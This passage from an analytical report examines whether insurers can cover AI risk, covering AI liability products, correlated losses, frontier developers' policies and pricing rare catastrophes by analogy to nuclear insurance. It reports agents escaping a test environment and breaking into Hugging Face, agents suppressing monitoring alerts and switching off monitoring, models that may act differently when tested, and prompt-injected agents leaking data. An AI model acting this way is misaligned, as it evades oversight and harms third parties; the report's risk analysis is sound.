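Armilla and Testudo are closer to ordinary liability insurers. Armilla started in April 2025 and sells policies backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital. It raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, the same month Testudo began selling to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Testudo compiles data on AI lawsuits, which grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The data help it judge which industries and uses attract lawsuits, but they are little help in judging whether one hospital runs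 its AI more carefully than another.

The most important newer entrant is probably CFC, a specialist insurer that wrote AI cover into seven of its product lines in June 2026. A customer can claim on a familiar policy, such as cyber or professional liability, without arguing over whether it covers AI. That fixes the problem of silent cover for the customer, but CFC learns nothing from the clearer wording about how careful the customer is. CSIS puts the highest limits across the specialist AI insurance market at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

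### Mapping 55 threats against 26 products

In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to map the whole market. They listed 55 threats, mostly from public catalogues that security specialists use, and compared them with 14 AI insurance products, six older types of policy and six sets of exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people separately judged whether the insurer covered the threat, excluded it, did not mention it in the policy or had taken no public position. They used language models to help find sources and check consistency, and settled disagreements by discussion.

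Only 461 combinations had any public position. Of those, 53% were covered, 28% were silent and 20% were excluded. These figures overstate how much insurers cover, because the researchers worked from public material rather than signed contracts. For example, they counted hallucination (a model inventing facts) as covered if a product page mentioned it. They acknowledge that they would have found substantially less cover if they had required stricter evidence.

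The method also favours insurers that describe their products broadly. AIUC scored as covering 44 of the 55 threats and Munich Re only 12, but a general phrase such as "AI agent failure" can count as covering dozens of threats, while a precise promise about accuracy counts for few. By contrast, Verisk's broad exclusion wording counted as excluding only three threats, though the researchers warn that its phrase "arising out of" could exclude many more in practice.

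CSIS reproduces a grid from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that shows much less coverage. It compares 14 AI risks with eight conventional types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The two grids differ mainly because Leung and colleagues include the new specialist products. The Geneva Association's grid is probably more relevant to a business that buys only ordinary policies.

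Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

- **Openly insured:** several insurers offer cover, as with hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift, in which a model gets less accurate as the world changes.
- **Silent:** older policies might pay, for example when employees use AI tools without permission.
- **Excluded:** particular insurers refuse the risk, though others may take it.
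- **Outside ordinary private insurance:** the risk itself fits badly with how insurance works.

The last tier contains three very different problems. The first is an agent that can read private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. A stranger can hide an instruction in the text that makes the agent send him the data, so the researchers would remove one of the three abilities before considering insurance. The second is a company lying about what its AI can do, which insurers have long refused to cover because the lying is deliberate. The third, many businesses' dependence on the same few models, is the only one that seems new to the researchers.

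Insurers also seem to choose what to cover more by what is easy to sell than by what goes wrong. In a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, the same researchers found none caused by model drift, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent threat, but only three products cover it. Drift may be more common than this suggests, because a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news.

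### Why shared models are the hardest case

Suppose an insurer sells $5 million of AI cover to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance a year of claiming the full amount. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totalling $50 million. If the businesses' failures are unrelated, annual premiums of $100 million would pay for 20 claims, and the insurer would get more than 20 less than once every 500 years on average.

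Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that an update breaks it for all of them. The expected cost is still $50 million a year, but the insurer would pay nothing in most years and owe $5 billion, or 50 years of premiums, in a year when the model broke. It would need access to that $5 billion at all times. If investors wanted 8% a year for putting it at risk, that alone would cost $400 million a year, four times what the customers pay.

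Selling more policies usually makes an insurer safer, but here each new customer adds another $5 million to the same loss. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covered this kind of accumulation across policyholders. They explain that it is harder to handle than a hurricane because a hurricane comes from outside and has a measurable strength, while a faulty model update has no obvious scale of severity that a contract could refer to.

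Gregory Allen, who wrote the September 2026 CSIS report, agrees that shared models are dangerous. He thinks cyber risk is different because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others running the same software. This overstates the difference, since NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update each hit many companies at once, and Allen cites CrowdStrike as an example of this. AI losses may well be more closely linked, but cyber insurers have faced linked losses for years.

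### Insurers can't see what their customers run

Allen thinks this is the most basic obstacle to insuring AI, and underwriters seem to agree. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market in 2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers collect little information about AI when they sell a policy.

This makes the problem of shared models worse. The insurer in the example could limit its worst loss to $1 billion by covering no more than 200 businesses that run the same model, but only if it asks every customer which model it uses and hears about every change. Allen argues, correctly, that the other obstacles become easier to fix once insurers have this sort of information, but it wouldn't make the losses independent. The insurer would be safer, but the other 800 businesses would still need cover elsewhere.

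Allen wants licensed independent verifiers and a federal database of AI incidents, so that insurers could check what customers tell them. AIUC's audits already check some of this for the agents it certifies. An insurer learns much more about an agent from an AIUC-1 report than from a questionnaire, but certification is voluntary, and the companies with the worst safeguards have little reason to apply.

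Insurers have even less access to the strongest models. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to vetted users. In June 2026, the broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models at all, because of such restrictions and because public tests have become too easy.

### Businesses that use AI, or the developers of frontier models?

Nearly all of this testing concerns businesses that deploy AI. Besides ElevenLabs and Immobiliare.it, the unofficial wiki page *AIUC-1* mentions certification for the automation company UiPath and the customer-service agent Fin. None of these companies trains frontier models. ElevenLabs does build its own voice models, and the insurer AXA XL sells a cyber extension only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. But AIUC tested what ElevenLabs' agents did in use, which isn't the same as inspecting how the company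 trained its models or who could steal them.

AIUC tells regulators that assessing a model alone can't show whether a company has set up an agent safely. Likewise, a tester can establish that a refund agent stays within its limits without learning whether the developer of the underlying model has lost control of a more powerful model in its laboratory.

Two of AIUC-1's requirements do concern the developer. A company must have safeguards against catastrophic misuse, and it must check its suppliers, including the model's provider. The supplier check probably achieves little with a frontier developer. According to CSIS, there are so few of these developers that even large customers accept contract terms they would refuse from other suppliers. A property website is therefore unlikely to be allowed to inspect OpenAI's research computers.

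Those computers matter because the models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an OpenAI experiment, through an unknown flaw in the software that contained them. An audit of a finished product would not have examined that experiment. AIUC's staff already attack AI systems as part of their job, so they could probably learn to inspect such experiments. But they would need a frontier developer to give them access and a policy that covered research accidents. Their report treats catastrophes from frontier AI as a separate problem that needs new instruments, such as a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

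## What insurance do frontier AI developers have?

Frontier developers don't publish their insurance policies, but a large technology company normally buys at least four kinds of liability cover. Insurers designed all four before AI agents existed, so a serious AI accident could fall outside all of them.

### Four ordinary policies

| Policy | What it mainly pays for | What it usually leaves out |
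|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injuries, damage to physical property and some defamation | Lost data and purely financial losses |
| Technology errors and omissions | Money that customers and others lose because a product or service went wrong | Injuries and physical damage |
| Cyber | The company's own costs after a security failure, and claims from others whom the failure harmed | Injuries and physical damage |
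| Directors' and officers' | Claims that directors ran the company badly, including shareholders' lawsuits | Injuries and physical damage |

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers for a week. The hospital loses $30 million, and a patient dies because treatment came too late.

The family's claim belongs under general liability, unless the insurer has added one of the new AI exclusions. It's less clear which policy would cover the hospital's $30 million. American general liability policies usually don't count data as property, so the developer would turn to its other policies. Errors and omissions insurance typically applies to work the company does for others, and the insurer could argue that an internal test wasn't work for anybody. Cyber insurance fits better, because it often covers claims that the policyholder's computers passed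 an attack on to someone else's. But underwriters wrote that wording with outside hackers and rogue employees in mind, not an agent that the developer built and ran itself.

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) says that unclear wording could leave AI claims in dispute between these two policies. Technology companies often buy both as a package from one insurer, which settles who would pay a claim, but that insurer might still not pay it. IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* quotes Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight: "where these claims fit is still kind of being figured out".

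AI developers may lack cover even for defamation, which general liability policies traditionally include. IAPP mentions Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that is suing Google because Google's AI search summaries falsely named it as a defendant in a lawsuit, and a customer cancelled a contract. Standard American policy wording excludes defamation by companies that provide internet search or content, and an insurer might well argue that a chatbot's developer is such a company.

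The directors' policy protects different people. In June 2026 Anthropic was worth $965 billion, a valuation that Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, asked the company to justify in its prospectus. If an accident cut that value by 10%, shareholders would lose $96.5 billion, and some would sue the directors for hiding the danger. Their lawsuit could use up the whole directors' policy without any money going to the hospital or the family.

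### Who would pay for the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Hugging Face's own losses would be the easier part to insure. They might include the cost of investigating the attack, rebuilding servers and dealing with worried customers. If Hugging Face has cyber insurance, its insurer would probably pay first and then try to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI would pass that claim to its own cyber or errors and omissions insurer, which could raise the same objections as in the hospital example.

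The model may have had victims besides Hugging Face. A coalition of 15 states says that it got into several computer networks before the days-long breach there, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. More victims wouldn't necessarily increase the insurance available, because policies commonly treat claims with the same cause as one claim with one limit.

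California's lawsuit is much harder to insure. The state claims that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning roughly that the company's conduct endangers the public, and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Liability insurance wouldn't normally pay for either. Running a safer laboratory is an ordinary business expense, and courts often treat giving up improper profits as returning money the company should never have had.

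A directors' policy might still pay some of the lawyers' fees, because a private company's policy often covers the company as well as its directors. But California bars insurers from providing a defence or paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the state's main laws against unfair competition and false advertising. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, so the insurer could refuse to defend any part of the case that rests on those laws.

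According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. That alone wouldn't void a policy, because negligence usually means failing to guard against something foreseeable, and liability insurance is meant to cover negligence. Boone reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which is a greater threat to its cover. California law doesn't let insurers pay for wilful harm, but knowingly taking a risk is different from intending harm, so OpenAI might keep its cover even if Bonta proved the accusation. An insurer could also ask what OpenAI knew when it applied for the policy and whether it disclosed it. Stronger evidence from the state that OpenAI knew about the danger would therefore improve the insurer's chances of not having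 to pay.

Some of that evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta's complaint cites a report published in October, in which the company said that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. It also cites a later OpenAI paper, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, lists publishing detailed technical and independent reports among the steps the company has taken since the break-in. The public probably benefits from those reports, but an insurer paying for OpenAI's defence might wish the company had written less, as cyber insurers' lawyers often do after a breach.

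Pusateri also objects that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. This objection might help OpenAI in court, but an insurer that covered several of those laboratories could face claims against each of them over the same problem.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's finances are easier to examine because it plans to sell shares to the public, which American law allows only after a company files a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26. In it, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI incident could be too big for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic adds that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted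 in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

These warnings are only weak evidence about insurance, because a company is harder to sue over dangers it listed in its prospectus, and Anthropic spent about 94 pages on them. Anthropic also says that insurers may lack the expertise as well as the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This detail is more informative, because a developer that doubts whether insurers understand its risks is unlikely to expect much from their inspections.

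According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic also discloses in the prospectus that it has given some customers uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain of their losses with no upper limit. Technology suppliers normally cap such promises. Suppose a bank that pays Anthropic $5 million a year faces a $2 billion lawsuit that the indemnity covers. Anthropic would owe $5 million if the indemnity were capped at one year's fees, but could owe the full $2 billion without a cap.

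Errors and omissions policies often exclude liability that a company took on by contract and wouldn't otherwise have had. Anthropic's most generous contractual promises could therefore be among its least insured liabilities. But suppliers' indemnities often cover copyright claims rather than accidents, so they may not matter much in a safety disaster.

The largest known test of a frontier developer's insurance came from a copyright lawsuit. A group of authors sued Anthropic over its use of their work, and the company agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which a judge gave preliminary approval in September 2025. The following month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements, according to Reuters (Dey, 2025). Sellers notes that the prospectus has since confirmed that insurance didn't pay the whole $1.5 billion.

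Neither article says how much the insurers paid, or whether they reached the policy limits or refused part of the claim. The difference matters for a safety accident, because Anthropic could try to buy more cover if its limits were too low, but a higher limit wouldn't have helped if its insurers said that the policies didn't apply.

Anthropic also disclosed that its directors' and officers' insurance is getting more expensive, understandably, since it is about to gain thousands of new shareholders who can sue it. Going public could also narrow the cover, because a listed company's directors' policy usually protects the company itself only against shareholders' claims. The policy might then pay nothing towards a lawsuit like California's.

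### OpenAI's reported $300 million

The best public figure for OpenAI's cover dates from October 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the company had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Dey summarised the report for Reuters, which couldn't verify it. The Financial Times got the figure from people familiar with the policy. Another person told the newspaper that the amount was much lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face.

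OpenAI used the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the newspaper that the insurance industry broadly lacks "enough capacity" for companies that provide AI models. He is better placed than most to know, and brokers earn commission by finding cover, so he has little reason to exaggerate its scarcity, except perhaps to prepare clients for high prices.

Even $300 million is modest by the standards of dangerous industries. American Nuclear Insurers provides $500 million for each nuclear site as the first layer of coverage alone.

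### Could a developer pay $20 billion itself?

One of the main arguments for making developers buy insurance is that they may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. Anthropic isn't, at least for a loss of $20 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of its available funds.

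Paying from profits would be slower. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so $20 billion is almost three years of operating profit at that rate. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion, despite a reported net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes after Anthropic's shares rose, and that investors have in effect already converted those notes.

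A more serious concern is that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about six times its cash. It will presumably pay for most of this out of future revenue, which might fall if an accident bad enough to produce a $20 billion judgment also drove away customers. Anthropic could sell new shares to fill the gap. At the June valuation, $20 billion would be about 2% of the company, and still only about 4% if the accident halved the company's value.

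OpenAI's ability to pay is less certain. It too could try to raise $20 billion by selling new shares, but investors may not offer good terms to a company that has just caused a disaster. OpenAI could probably pay over several years, but it might not be able to pay the full amount within a month.

With a policy of this size, the developer has far more to lose than its insurers. Suppose a developer as rich as Anthropic has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $20 billion loss, and a policy with OpenAI's reported limit of $300 million. The expected loss is $200 million a year, of which the insurers bear $3 million and the developer the rest. If an expected loss of $197 million a year doesn't make the developer's managers careful, the insurers' $3 million won't add much incentive. An insurer's inspector might still notice something the managers had missed, but the developer could hire an inspector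 without buying insurance.

The argument is much stronger for poorer developers and bigger disasters. If a developer had only $5 billion, victims awarded $20 billion would recover at most a quarter of it unless investors rescued the developer. Anthropic's cash would cover only about a quarter of a $500 billion loss, and its shares might be almost worthless by then.

In a bankruptcy, victims would also share what was left with other creditors. If victims claimed $200 billion and computing suppliers claimed $300 billion, $131 billion in cash would pay both groups about 26 cents on the dollar. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. That may lead its managers to care about harm the company could never pay for, but only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty.

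According to Dey, OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, possibly through a captive. If the captive held $10 billion that OpenAI couldn't spend on computers, victims would have a better chance of being paid. But nobody outside OpenAI would have a new reason to inspect the company unless the captive bought reinsurance.

### Has an insurer inspected one?

No public account describes an insurer examining a frontier developer's safety in depth. IAPP reports only early signs that insurers consider AI practices when deciding whether to cover businesses in general. An inspection could have happened confidentially and never become public. But Anthropic had a good opportunity to mention one to investors worried about its risks, and press coverage of its prospectus mentions insurers only to say that they may be unable to pay. Anthropic isn't opposed to all scrutiny, since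 Mowshowitz says that it will accept evaluators embedded in the company.

The way brokers put together large policies may be part of the reason. One insurer rarely takes all of a $300 million risk, so a broker usually builds a tower, in which one insurer pays the first losses, a second pays once the first has reached its limit, and so on. The insurers higher in the tower often adopt the first one's wording and rely heavily on its questions.

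Suppose 15 insurers take $20 million each, and each sees a 2% chance per year of losing all of it. Each expects to pay $400,000 a year, so none would spend $1 million to inspect the developer. Together they expect to pay $6 million a year, so a $1 million inspection would be worthwhile if it prevented a sixth of that. A broker could try to arrange a shared inspection like the nuclear pool's, but the insurer at the bottom of the tower would have to persuade the other 14 to help pay for it.

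## Can anyone price an AI catastrophe that has never happened?

Trout suggests that a frontier developer's catastrophe policy should pay at least about $2 billion. No developer has yet caused a loss that large, so an insurer would have to set a price without a record of how often such losses happen.

### What goes into the premium

A premium has to cover expected losses and expenses, a return for the investors whose money backs the policy, and a margin in case the insurer's estimates are wrong. Suppose any disaster would use up the whole $2 billion. The expected annual loss is $20 million if the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 100, but $200,000 if it is 1 in 10,000.

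Either way, the insurer must be able to pay $2 billion. If it keeps the full amount in reserve and its investors want an 8% annual return on that money, the reserve costs $160 million a year, more than either expected loss. The table assumes that expenses are 15% of the premium.

| Part of the premium | Chance of 1 in 100 | Chance of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $20 million | $0.2 million |
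| Return on the reserve | $160 million | $160 million |
| Expenses | $32 million | $28 million |
| Total, before any load for uncertainty | $212 million | $188 million |

The second developer is a hundred times safer than the first but pays only 11% less. At these prices, the premium gives a developer little reason to become safer.

The reserve can cost less than this. If the insurer keeps the money in government bonds that pay 4%, its customers only have to cover the other 4%, or $80 million. The insurer can also use the same reserve for other disasters, since a Florida hurricane or a Japanese earthquake is unlikely to come in the same year as an AI disaster. If ten unrelated risks shared the $160 million equally, the two developers would pay about $36 million and $16 million before expenses, a substantial discount for the safer one.

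Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit. The cost of the reserve could account for most of that price, so these insurers don't necessarily see a 6% to 10% chance of disaster.

Nuclear insurers had a minimum price for the same reason. Wood (1981) reports in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that the general manager of their pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover. At that rate, a $2 billion policy would cost $2 million a year, ten times the expected loss if the chance of a full payout were 1 in 10,000 a year. A developer already paying such a minimum would not get a lower premium by becoming safer.

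Uncertainty raises the price further. Suppose the insurer asks ten experts for the odds, and nine say 1 in 10,000 while the tenth says 1 in 100. If it weights their estimates equally, the average is about 1 in 900 and the expected loss is $2.2 million. The tenth expert's estimate accounts for more than 90% of that, so the insurer needs to know whether that expert is unreliable or is the only one who has studied the risk properly.

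### Working without a loss record

An insurer with no accidents to count can try to work out how one would happen. Nuclear engineers call this probabilistic safety analysis. They list the ways a failure could start, estimate the chance that each safeguard would then fail, and multiply the chances.

One path to catastrophe at an AI developer might begin with an agent trying to break out of a test environment. Suppose the chance of an attempt this year is 20%, the chance that the barrier fails is 10%, the chance that monitoring misses the escape is 25%, and the chance that an unnoticed agent does $2 billion of harm is 2%. The chance of that harm occurring by this path is the product of the four, or 1 in 10,000.

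The 25% has to be the chance that monitoring fails when the agent has already beaten the barrier. An agent that can do that may well be able to switch off the monitoring too. If it always could, the answer would be 1 in 2,500. The calculation also leaves out other paths, such as thieves stealing the model, and any path nobody has thought of. Wood points out that every omission makes the total too low.

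This has been a serious problem in practice. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical analysis of nuclear accidents, reports that almost all such studies have found that engineers' models dramatically underestimate the risk. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to use these models only to supplement its traditional engineering methods, because there had been so few accidents to check them against.

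Scenarios help more with the size of a loss. An insurer might imagine that an agent shuts down a regional power grid for a week, and then add up the damage. The total depends heavily on which losses the insurer counts. Trout lists two estimates of the insured losses from a cyber catastrophe in the United States, $23.8 billion and $30 billion, alongside a scenario in which the American economy loses $1.1 trillion over five years. These amounts are of little use for setting a premium without an estimate of how likely each loss is.

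The $30 billion estimate is a probable maximum loss, the amount that insurers expect a catastrophe to exceed in only one year in 250 (some use one in 100). Insurers use this measure to decide how much money to keep available, but it works badly for a single rare disaster. If the $2 billion policy were an insurer's only business and the yearly chance of a claim were 1 in 100, the probable maximum loss would be the full $2 billion. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be zero, because the insurer would expect a claim far less often than once in 250 years.

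### Attempts to price AI risk

Recent attempts to price AI risk mostly concern businesses that use AI. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices an AI agent's mistakes from a record of its actions. It gives each action a risk score, then adds 60% of the average score to 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. If an agent takes eight actions that score 0.05 and two that score 0.5, its average is 0.14 but its combined score is 0.284. This seems sensible, since an agent that occasionally takes much riskier actions than usual should cost more to insure than its average score suggests.

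However, the researchers had no claims records, so they drew the agents' true failure rates from a probability distribution. Their results can show how well the formula recovers those simulated rates, but not whether it would predict real claims.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulated insurance market in which premiums cover expected losses, losses under stress, expenses and the cost of capital. Catastrophic losses in the simulation are much larger than ordinary ones. The researchers varied the overall pricing multiplier between 2.65 and 3.25 but kept the numbers that control how much larger catastrophic losses are fixed, even though those numbers matter most to a frontier developer's insurer.

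Data is scarcest for losses that happen together. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) concludes that insurers can estimate how closely AI losses are linked only by using data from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty model updates. That data could show how many customers a shared failure hits at once, but it would reveal very little about how often an AI model helps someone make a weapon. AIUC's own report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, accepts that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse.

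### What evaluations and near misses could add

Nobody appears to have published a method for turning a frontier model's evaluations into a premium, but evaluations could replace some of the guesses in a causal model. If a developer staged 3,000 break-out attempts and the barrier held every time, the insurer could be 95% confident that the barrier fails in less than 0.1% of such attempts. Using that figure instead of the guessed 10% would reduce the estimated chance of disaster in the example to less than 1 in a million.

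But an insurer would be wrong to charge for odds of 1 in a million. A real agent might try something the testers hadn't, and it might behave differently if it could tell a test from real use. The test also doesn't measure the last step, the 2% chance that an escaped agent does $2 billion of harm. That chance depends on which systems the agent reaches and how well defended they are.

Near misses may be a better guide. The NRC's staff studied malfunctions at nuclear plants and estimated the chance that each would have ended in core damage (damage to the reactor's fuel). They added up the chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992) reports that a single fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93% of the total for 1975.

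An AI insurer could do the same. Suppose six developers together report 40 minor incidents in a year, each of which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a $2 billion disaster, and one serious escape that had a 1 in 50 chance. The chances add up to 2.4%, or about 1 in 250 for each developer. The escape contributes five-sixths of that, so the price depends heavily on the 1 in 50 estimate. The NRC's staff had a similar difficulty, and though they trusted the downward trend in their results, they warned that the actual level of risk was very uncertain.

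This method also depends on developers reporting their near misses honestly. If a developer hid the escape, the insurer would calculate odds of 1 in 1,500.

### Did nuclear insurers get the odds right?

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster comes from nuclear power. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' estimate was 50 times higher, although Trout describes the gap as two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). He says later experience showed that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

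*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) explains how the insurers' figure for the rate of major accidents was derived from their premiums. The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor a year, of which $266,000 was left for claims after 30% went to expenses. If a major accident cost the insurers $92.5 million, they would break even if one happened about every 350 reactor-years. After adjustments for investment income and refunds, and a similar calculation for property insurance, the final estimate was about one in 400 reactor-years, with extremes of around one in 200 and one in 750.

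Using this as evidence of foresight has two problems. The premiums were from 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then American commercial reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one such accident, so an insurer could have got close to 1 in 400 just by counting. The official estimate is also for a different event, a melted core, while the insurers' estimate is for an accident that leads to large claims. Chernick and colleagues wrote that the two were "not necessarily inconsistent".

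Wood's test is fairer because it uses prices from before the accident. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, testified about nuclear premiums at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers then charged $1,625 per $1 million of cover for losses between $20 million and $40 million. This was the relevant range because the accident's claims had been settled for $25 million when Wood wrote. About 58% of the premium was for claims, which implies odds of 1 in 1,060 per reactor-year. The official study implied odds of 1 in 33,000 for an accident of that size.

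The accident came after about 500 reactor-years. The chance of such an accident by then was only 1.5% under the official odds but about 38% under the insurers' odds, which is about 25 times as high. The accident is much better evidence against the official study than for the insurers' exact figure, since odds of 1 in 300 per reactor-year would have made it even more likely.

The cost of the accident also kept rising, to about $71 million by 2003. In 1973 insurers charged their minimum price for that part of the cover, which implies odds of about 1 in 1,700. That is still a much better estimate than the official study's, but a minimum price may not reflect what anybody believed about the odds.

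| Source | Event | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Melted core | 1 in 20,000 |
| Reactor Safety Study, as Wood used it | Accident with $25 million of damage | 1 in 33,000 |
| Insurers' prices in 1973 | Accident with $25 million of damage | 1 in 1,060 |
| Insurers' prices in 1981 | Accident with large claims | About 1 in 400 |
| Worldwide record by 2012 | Core damage | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 5,000 |

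The last row comes from *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), which counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. Such events have been 5 to 12 times rarer than the insurers' 1981 prices implied, and 4 to 10 times more common than the official estimate, so neither was clearly more accurate on this comparison. The insurers' 1973 prices were somewhat closer, off by a factor of two to five.

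Reactors also improved after Three Mile Island. According to Taylor, one important backup cooling system became 5 to 100 times more reliable. The insurers of the 1970s may therefore have been right about the reactors they were insuring, even if later reactors did better. Trout cites Taylor's memo as proof that the insurers were more accurate, but Taylor didn't discuss insurers in it.

The insurers probably did judge the risk better than the government before the accident, though some of this may have been caution rather than insight. Wood notes that a premium can include an extra charge for bearing the risk, in which case the insurers thought an accident less likely than their prices implied. Chernick and colleagues doubted that this charge was large, because a total loss would have cost the insurers they looked at less than 1% of their net worth. Either way, a cautious guess did better than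 a detailed model that had probably left things out, which is encouraging for anyone who has to price AI risk with even less data.

### September 11 and the pandemic

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks caused about $80 billion in damage and cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

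Insurers now have models of terrorism risk, and Trout reports that underwriters consider them very uncertain but better than nothing. Government backstops have also made the risk easier to cover.

Life insurers came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well because they had studied past epidemics and European rules already required them to hold money against a pandemic. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income took heavy losses. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. Cyber insurers also paid for a surge in attacks that few had expected.

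Trout concludes that insurers competently price "known unknowns", risks they recognise but can't measure well, but fail badly on "unknown unknowns", risks they haven't considered at all. He adds that September 11 and the lockdowns surprised governments, markets and other businesses just as much as insurers.

His examples don't fit the distinction neatly. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and had seen attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they failed to imagine one a hundred times as expensive. Many of the insurers that lost money on lockdowns had thought about pandemics and believed their policies excluded them. Their mistake was partly in the wording. A risk is easy to call unknown after insurers have mispriced it, so the distinction is less useful for predicting which risks they will misprice next.

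The insurers that succeeded also had help. Life insurers had records of earlier epidemics, and nuclear and cyber insurers had limits and exclusions that protected them from the worst losses. Of these cases, only the pandemic really tested whether insurers had priced a catastrophe correctly, and the insurers that had done so had the best data.

### Which kind of risk is AI?

By Trout's definition, most AI disasters that people worry about are known unknowns. Insurers have clearly thought of them, since they already tend to exclude failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological or nuclear weapons. Trout also wants lawmakers to consider requiring insurers to search systematically for new threats. This would probably make their lists longer, but insurers can list a threat and still misprice it. Terrorism was already on the list in 2001, and an insurer could correctly list "agent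 escapes from a test" and still be wrong about its cost by a factor of a hundred.

Insurers will be very slow to correct such mistakes from experience. To rule out a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster at each developer with 95% confidence, an insurer would need about 300 developer-years without one, which would take 50 years with six developers.

Even that assumes the risk stays the same. Developers replace their models so often that, for most of those years, they would have been using weaker models than those the insurer now covers.

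Losses that strike several policyholders at once, such as businesses that all run the same model, are even harder to price. Leung and colleagues think insurers can at least partly judge how often such a model will fail, because AI companies publish some of their incident history.

The same problem could affect policies sold to the developers themselves. Suppose an insurer sells $2 billion of cover to each of six developers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster each year. If their disasters are unrelated, a single $2 billion reserve is enough in all but about one year in 700. Each developer pays $20 million for expected losses and about $27 million for its share of the reserve, about $47 million in total before expenses.

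Now suppose all six use the same flawed training method, so that in one year out of 100 they all have a disaster together. The expected losses haven't changed, but the insurer needs $12 billion in reserve, and each developer has to pay $180 million. An insurer could know each developer's risk perfectly and still misprice the coverage by a factor of nearly four. To avoid that, its inspectors would have to find out what the developers have in common, which is probably among the things developers least want to reveal.

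### The winner's curse

Competition can also make prices less accurate through the winner's curse, since developers will tend to buy from the insurer with the lowest estimate of their risk.

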